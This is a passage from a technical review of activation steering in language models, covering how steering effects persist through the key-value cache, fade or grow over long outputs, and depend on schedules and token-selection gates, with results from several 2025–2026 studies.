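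How altered keys produce a preference in Llama is less clear. They may draw more attention to a zone, which should make the model more likely to name that zone whichever question it answers. The reversal with the "avoid" question is evidence against this explanation, but Berg and Kaiser report it for whole steered caches, not for caches with just the keys steered. Asking the "avoid" question with the keys-only cache would test the explanation.

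### What later tokens make of the trace

The altered entries seem to act as information about the zone. Berg and Kaiser made a person called Maya the visitor instead of the model, then steered the descriptions of her visits. The model's own choice moved about as much as when it was the visitor. The ratios between the two effects were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models, but ranged from 0.64 to 1.22 under other wordings of the question. The steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose.

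The trace's effect also depends on the model that processes it. Berg and Kaiser gave the same steered text and the same vector to four versions of OLMo from successive stages of its training. Both the text and the vector had small effects in the base model. These effects grew mostly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The base model's own pleasantness vector had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the one they used, so the direction already existed, and training may have taught the model to use it when choosing. But the text also had little effect in the base model, which may respond weakly to a request to choose a zone because it was not trained to answer questions. Berg and Kaiser think it is relevant to AI welfare that choices depend on these states, but say this leaves open whether any experience accompanies them.

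Berg and Kaiser cite Sauers and colleagues (2026), who found emotion-related traces in activations hundreds of tokens after a short steering intervention. Such a trace is weaker evidence than a changed choice, since the model may not use the trace.

The trace could be the vector itself, or a new internal state that the model builds from it and then maintains. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests a version of this question within a single pass through the layers. It adds a vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between have computed. In all fourteen cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the effect on word tasks disappeared unless the researchers subtracted the vector late in the network. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.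 The models therefore did not quickly convert the vector into a state that preserved the effect without it. If the same holds for pleasantness vectors, most of the altered cache entries would carry traces of $s$ itself, and later tokens would have to keep reading them.

#### Detecting an earlier injection

A model can sometimes report a vector after it has been removed. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "death" or "programming" to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed a first message and a prewritten reply. They then removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that it would answer "yes". The words were the same with and without the vector, so any difference in that probability had to come from the key-value cache.

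By default, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% after one. The researchers then added to the first message a document that explained how cached keys and values carry earlier states forward and summarised evidence that models can detect injections. With the document, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Adding the document also increased the number of steered tokens, because it was in the first message, which the model processed under steering. Filler text of the same length helped little with this question, so the document's content did matter. With a vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, every document helped and the filler helped most. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, rose from 68% with no document to 84% with filler. The larger number of steered tokens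 may explain part of that gain.

The cache also carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. Using the logit lens to read the answer at layer 62 of 64, they found up to 1.66 bits of this information, out of a possible 3.17. The model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the right answer, and never picked "cats" or "bread". Because the right number changed with each shuffle, a leftover tendency to write words related to the concept could not produce this result.

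The signal for "yes" was stronger inside the model than in its output. It appeared around layer 48, came close to 100% near layer 60 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. An altered cache can therefore strongly affect a later token's activations while barely changing the next word.

Whether such answers count as introspection is disputed. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* asks whether injection also pushes models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and argues that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts below 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the shift on these harder questions exceeded the shift on the question about injected thoughts. They also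 accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that identifying the concept shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Persistence is still enough for studying how steering propagates.

Llama 3.3 70B was less accurate with the document about introspection (37.9%) than with no document (75.2%), the opposite of the pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder.

### A test in which the cache did almost nothing

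Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried to make Qwen3 1.7B, a small reasoning model, check its own work less often, and got a very different result. Vitenko trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn a description back into an activation. At 35 points in one solution where Qwen3 was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead. The steering vector was the average change in the rebuilt activations.

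The method adds the vector at layer 20 of 28, only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning. The vector has the same norm as the activation it is added to. On GSM8K, steering shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

To see what the altered cache entries did, Vitenko ran each of 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens in all) through the model twice, first with the vector added at the same breaks as before and then without it. Vitenko then divided each token's probability in the first run by its probability in the second.

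About 1% of the tokens came directly after a steered break, where the vector acts on the prediction itself. Their median ratio was 793. Since no probability exceeds 1, the unsteered model gave at least half of these tokens a probability of at most 0.13%. The vector could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and their median ratio was 1.00. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of them and above 10 for only 30.

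Steering in VERS therefore works mainly by changing how each paragraph opens. The new opening words then shape the rest of the paragraph through the text channel. Vitenko adds the vector again at the next paragraph break, so a lasting trace of the earlier addition is not needed to explain why the model still expressed less self-doubt in late paragraphs.

### Why the two results differ

The two experiments share a method, since both compare caches with and without steering for the same words. Almost everything else differs.

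| | Berg and Kaiser | Vitenko |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that carry the vector | About half of the conversation | About 1% of the answer |
| Length of the vector relative to the activation | 0.15 to 0.70 | 1 |
| Steered layer | The middle one | 20 of 28 |
| What they measure | Odds between two labels at one later point | Probability of each token in the text |
| Behaviour | Preference for a zone | Doubting the previous step |

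The share of steered tokens probably matters most. If a head attended evenly to all earlier tokens, its value-path contribution (strength times steered share) would be about 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in OLMo and 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 in VERS, a fifteenfold difference. Real heads attend unevenly. A question that names a zone probably directs attention to the tokens about that zone, which would widen the gap.

Adding the vector at the later layer reduces the effect further. A vector added at layer 20 of 28 alters the cache in fewer than a third of the layers. When Pustovit edited cached values only in the last third of the layers, the results were about the same as with no edit.

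The measures also differ in what they can detect. Berg and Kaiser measure one point where two meaningless labels compete, so a small push shows up clearly. Most tokens in a text are much more predictable. The table shows how the 1.75 log-odds push from the OLMo conversation would affect tokens with different starting probabilities.

| Probability without steering | Ratio if the push favours the token | Ratio if the push goes against it |
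|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

We would thus expect a median of 1.00 if most tokens were near certain, even if the cache pushed strongly on all of them. The 99.1% figure is better evidence. If a tenth of the tokens had been open choices and the cache had pushed them this hard, about a tenth of the ratios would have fallen outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but fewer than one in a hundred did. Those exceptions still total about 17,000 tokens, or 22 per answer, and a few of them could be at points where a solution takes a different course.

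The behaviour that VERS changes also occurs mostly at the tokens that the test excludes. The model usually expresses doubt at the start of a paragraph, with a word such as "Wait", and Vitenko steered at every break. A cached trace would most plausibly suppress doubt at the same tokens that the vector affects directly, so the ratio of 793 includes any contribution from the cache. To measure that contribution, a researcher could steer every break but one and compare the probability of "Wait" at the unsteered break with and without the earlier edits in the cache.

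The content of the vectors may also matter. Vitenko's vector came from edits to a prediction about the next sentence, which is of little use once that sentence exists. Berg and Kaiser averaged activations over whole passages, so their vector represents something that stays true for many tokens, and their final question depends on it. The injection experiments suggest that the question matters too, since whether the trace reached the output depended largely on the wording of the prompt. VERS includes no question about anything its vector encodes.

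## Why the effect fades, holds or grows over long outputs

Adding a vector only to the prompt steers a fixed number of tokens. As the reply gets longer, those tokens make up a smaller share of what each new token can attend to, so the effect should fade. Adding the vector to every generated token instead raises the share of steered tokens, so the effect should hold or grow. Measured results don't always fit this pattern, partly because the words a model has already written also influence what it writes next.

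### Dilution over a growing reply

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, all steered, and a head gives every token the same score. After $n$ generated tokens, the steered share of its attention is

$$\rho = \frac{20}{20+n}$$

The share is 1 when the model predicts its first word, about 0.17 after 100 generated tokens and 0.04 after 500. If the attention weights are unchanged, the head's contribution from $s$ shrinks in proportion.

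Real heads do not attend evenly, so the table also includes a head that scores every prompt token 3 points higher than every generated token, and a head whose scores fall by 0.05 for each token of distance.

| Generated tokens | Even attention | Head that favours the prompt | Head that favours recent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
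| 500 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

After 100 tokens, the head that gives more weight to the prompt still picks up most of the vector, while the head that gives more weight to recent tokens picks up almost none. Steering can also change how much a head attends to the steered tokens, because the shift in their keys raises or lowers their attention scores.

The table counts only attention to the steered tokens, but generated tokens also pass the effect on, so it can outlast direct attention to the prompt. When a head in layer 16 reads the steered prompt, it writes a trace into the current token's stream, and heads in layer 17 can later read that trace from the token's cached entries. If the trace affected those heads as much as the same amount of $s$, and attention were even, the signal in layer 17 would be 0.46 instead of 0.17 after 100 tokens, and 0.16 instead of 0.04 after 500. The trace points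 in a different direction from $s$, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

No study discussed here measured how the effect of a prompt-only vector changes from one output token to the next. The closest evidence comes from lengthening the prompt. This greatly weakened Bao and colleagues' four-token steering in both Gemma models but weakened it much less in Qwen2.5 32B, probably because Qwen's heads kept attending to the steered tokens.

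### A weaker signal does not always mean weaker behaviour

The internal signal and the visible behaviour can fade at different rates. Suppose a behaviour has log-odds of −3 without steering, a probability of about 5%, and the full signal adds 12. With even attention, dilution gives:

| Generated tokens | Signal left | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9 | 99.99% |
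| 20 | 50% | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 17% | −1 | 27% |
| 500 | 4% | −2.5 | 7% |

The signal loses half its strength in the first 20 tokens, but the behaviour hardly changes. Over the next 80 tokens, the behaviour mostly disappears. Doubling the strength delays this drop. The probability of the behaviour is then 73% after 100 tokens, but only 11% after 500. A success rate near 100% is therefore weak evidence that the signal has not faded.

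The behaviour can also seem to fade while the signal stays constant, because longer replies have more chances to fail. If a reply must be entirely in lowercase and each word has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, 90% of 100-word replies comply, but only 61% of 500-word replies do.

### The words already written

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) describes a case where the internal signal grows along the output while the behaviour barely changes. The researchers wanted to mark a model's text so they could later identify its source. They added a random vector, with 99.7% of its entries zero, to a middle layer at every generated token, for up to 512 tokens. They then passed the finished text through the same model without steering and compared the model's activations with the vector.

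The cosine similarity with the steering vector rose with token position. For a vector not used to steer the text, it stayed around zero or fell below it. A classifier trained to identify which of several vectors had steered a text did little better than chance on the earliest tokens and much better on later ones.

The signal at any single token is weak. In a test with two candidate vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, the vector with the higher similarity was the right one for 62.9% of tokens. Combining all the tokens of a text by vote identified the right vector for 84.6% of texts, and for 77.8% after another model had paraphrased them.

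The second run contained no vector, so only the words could carry the signal. We would expect the observed rise along the text if later tokens draw on more of these words. Ardoin and colleagues steered every token, and each new word could add to the evidence, so a vector applied only to the prompt might not produce the same rise.

The researchers found no obvious artifacts in the steered text, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. The signal also depends on which model reads the text. When Llama models read text from a steered Ministral model, the classifiers scored between 0.51 and 0.65 on whole texts, close to guessing. So a related model can detect a steering direction in text even when a human reader would miss it.

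### When every new token carries the vector

If the vector is added only to generated tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives steered tokens a growing share as the output gets longer. With a 20-token prompt, that share is zero at first, 50% after 20 generated tokens, 83% after 100 and 96% after 500. Each new token also receives the vector directly, in addition to the steering it picks up from cached tokens.

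In tests by Gao and colleagues, the limit on the vector's strength was 50 or 80 when it was applied to every generated token, 5 when applied to every prompt token, and 3 when applied to all tokens. The limit was therefore highest on generated tokens, although we might expect this build-up to lower it. A judge model decided when an output had broken down, and it agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 outputs.

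The amount of steering that attention heads pick up cannot explain these limits. The longest replies in those tests were 32 tokens. After a 20-token prompt and a reply of that length, a head that attends equally to all tokens would give 62% of its attention to the steered tokens. At strength 50, it would add about 31 times the steering value vector, ignoring normalization. With every token steered at strength 3, it would add only 3 times that vector, yet the outputs break down.

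The two cases may differ in how much of the prompt they leave intact. Steering every prompt token distorts all the stored keys and values that describe the question, while steering only the reply, or only the last prompt token, leaves most of them unchanged. This would also explain why steering the reply as well as the prompt lowers the limit only from 5 to 3. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the limit for generated tokens could fall in longer replies, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens would give the intact prompt 38% of it after 32 tokens and 4% after 500.

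#### Fifty paragraphs of repeated steering

Vitenko reports the longest series of measurements by position, using a vector that makes a small reasoning model express less doubt. In an early test, adding the vector at every paragraph break removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt paragraphs at every position from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. This shows that the model does not become less responsive to repeated additions, but gives little evidence of how long the effect of a single addition lasts.

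The test could miss some fading. A removal rate this close to 100% would barely change if the vector's effect weakened somewhat. The test also counts only 13 English words and phrases, such as "Wait", so it misses doubt expressed in other ways, including in other languages. On competition problems, the steered 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

The vector also works when applied late in an output. In another test, the model reasoned normally until its answer had settled, meaning that four trial answers in a row agreed. Vitenko then continued from the same text with and without steering. Steering cut the remaining reasoning by 75%, even though the context contained only unsteered text in the model's default style.

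When the vector is subtracted, its effect can grow because every added paragraph ends in another break, where the vector acts again. At a quarter of the usual strength, the number of doubt paragraphs rose from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer, and the answers became 35% longer. At full strength, there were about 195 extra doubt paragraphs per answer, and 55% of answers reached the length limit. Longer answers explain only part of the growth, because at full strength doubt paragraphs also became more than twice as frequent per token. We can't tell from the totals whether each addition had a larger effect than the one before.

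### When one word settles the matter

Some behaviours depend on a single choice. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) added vectors for verb tense and aspect (whether an action is complete, ongoing or repeated) at every step of generation. For random sentences, the best settings produced the intended tense without broken text 94% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 96% in Qwen2.5 7B.

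The vectors often changed more than the grammar. Three different prompts for a random sentence, steered towards the present tense, all made Llama write about a 25-year-old man or woman. The researchers therefore looked more closely at where to steer, using a task in which Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while a vector pushed it towards the past tense:

| Where the vector was added | Output |
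|---|---|
| Every verb token in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Only the final prompt token | It is snowing. |
| The generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| The final token at successive generation steps | It was a day... |

The model predicts the verb from the token before it, so a vector added at that token can affect the choice of verb through all four routes. Steering at the verb itself is too late to change it, because "is" is already in the text. Once the model has written "was", the rest of this short sentence needs no more steering, and continuing to steer pulls it off topic.

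The results for steering the prompt fit the idea that the effect depends on what share of the tokens read by attention heads are steered. To repeat the sentence, the model has to copy a verb from the prompt, and steering only one of the two verb tokens leaves the other unsteered for heads to read. Steering the prompt failed when the model had to convert a sentence into another tense, a task that Klerings and colleagues suggest requires more complex grammatical processing. The comparison covers only two tenses and three examples per task, so it is useful mainly for showing how precise the timing of steering can be.

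### Schedules that start strong and fade

If an early choice settles the rest of a reply, a researcher can steer hard at the start and then let go. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, uses a strength that depends on the generation step $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the steering strength is 400 at the first step, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The method also rescales each steered activation to its original length. The vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, each with its own direction. Xie picked one feature that activated when the prompt contained worked solutions.

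The fading schedule is based on the assumption that the vector only has to start the model on step-by-step reasoning, which the model can then continue without it. Results from two models fit this assumption. In Gemma 2 2B, a constant strength of 600 made the model repeat the word "Since", and a constant 200 kept some accuracy but did worse than the fading schedule. In Gemma 2 9B, faster decay ($k = 3$ and $k = 4$) worked better than slower decay ($k = 1$ and $k = 2$).

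The next table suggests why a few steps are enough. It gives accuracy on school-level word problems (GSM8K).

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| Fading vector | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| One opening word, "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2% | 69.6% |

An opening word worked almost exactly as well as the vector. The text itself can therefore carry the lasting effect, with little need for the vector to leave a trace in the cache. The word "To" played much the same role for Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector in Qwen.

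Formatting seems to work differently. Xie kept the strength constant when steering Gemma 2 9B towards JSON (a structured data format) or lowercase text. A difference-in-means vector produced valid JSON in 97.6% of replies, all of which began with "fastjson". Adding "JSON" to the end of the prompt gave 67.1%, and adding "fastjson" also did worse than the vector, so the vector must contribute more than the opening word. It may need to act throughout the reply, or its early effect may be enough to shape the later words. Fading the strength on the same task would show which. Zhu and Zhu got mixed results from fading strengths on refusal, tone and answer format.

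Vitenko's final method uses nearly the opposite schedule. It leaves the first 256 generated tokens unsteered, then adds the vector at constant strength at every paragraph break. This delay worked better on a development set. The model can express doubt at each new paragraph, so the effect of steering only at the start would have to last through all the text in between. Fading and delayed schedules can each suit different tasks.

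### Gates that choose the tokens

A researcher can use the model's activations to choose which tokens to steer, rather than fixing the schedule in advance. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) limit the share of generated tokens that may receive the vector and compare ways of choosing those tokens. At each token they measure alignment, meaning how far the activation points in the target direction.

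The simpler gate steers the tokens with the lowest alignment. The other, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short of a target level. The longer the text has stayed below that target, the more likely CLABS is to steer the next token. A brief dip therefore uses less of the budget than a sustained drift.

To show that this feedback is stable, the researchers assume a simple rule for how alignment changes. If $x_t$ is the alignment at token $t$ and $\beta_0$ is its default level, the rule amounts to

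$$x_{t+1} - \beta_0 = \phi\,(x_t - \beta_0) + g\,m_t + \eta_t$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ is steered and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the size of the push, and $\eta_t$ is noise. The number $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current gap between alignment and its default $\beta_0$ that carries over to the next token. Without steering, alignment drifts back to $\beta_0$.

With $\phi = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, steering one token raises the next token's alignment by 1. This gain falls to 0.41 after four more tokens and 0.11 after ten. Steering every token holds alignment at 5, and steering a fifth of them gives an average of 1.

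This equation assumes that the model always returns to the same default, with no term for steered words that change it. In the text-marking experiments, the unsteered model's activations still leaned towards the vector when it read steered text, and leaned further at later tokens. If behavioural vectors do the same, $\beta_0$ should shift during a long reply. The equation also leaves out old cache entries, whose effect need not fade at one fixed rate. Eshraghi and colleagues present the equation as a linear approximation and do not claim that their stability result covers the full model.

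The equation also does not match the paper's own results. It gives the average alignment over a long reply as $\beta_0 + gp/(1-\phi)$, where $p$ is the share of steered tokens. This average does not depend on which tokens are steered, so random steering should do as well on average as either gate. But in tests on two models and three target behaviours, both gates changed behaviour more than other methods with the same budget. CLABS did best when the budget was small. The gates also preserved fluency better than the other budgeted methods.

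The equation must therefore leave out whatever makes the choice of tokens matter. Steering might have more effect on a poorly aligned token than on one that already matches the target. Or the behaviour might depend on the worst part of a reply, as with toxicity, where one bad phrase is enough to make the reply toxic. Steering during lapses would then help even if the average stayed the same.

Vitenko tried a gate for a different purpose, to stop the vector from removing useful checks. In unsteered answers to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. A simple classifier could partly predict these useful checks from the model's activations. Given one break before a useful check and one that was not, it ranked the first higher 84% of the time. The gate skipped steering at breaks where the classifier predicted a useful check, and at the next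 three breaks.

On 400 hard problems, this gate shortened answers by 20.1%, compared with 29.5% for a control that skipped the same share of breaks at random. Its accuracy was 1.0 percentage point lower than the control's, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The classifier was trained on unsteered text, and steering changes the activations it reads later in an answer. Skipping the vector at one break also leaves the earlier paragraphs unchanged, and if they express no doubt, the model may continue without expressing any.
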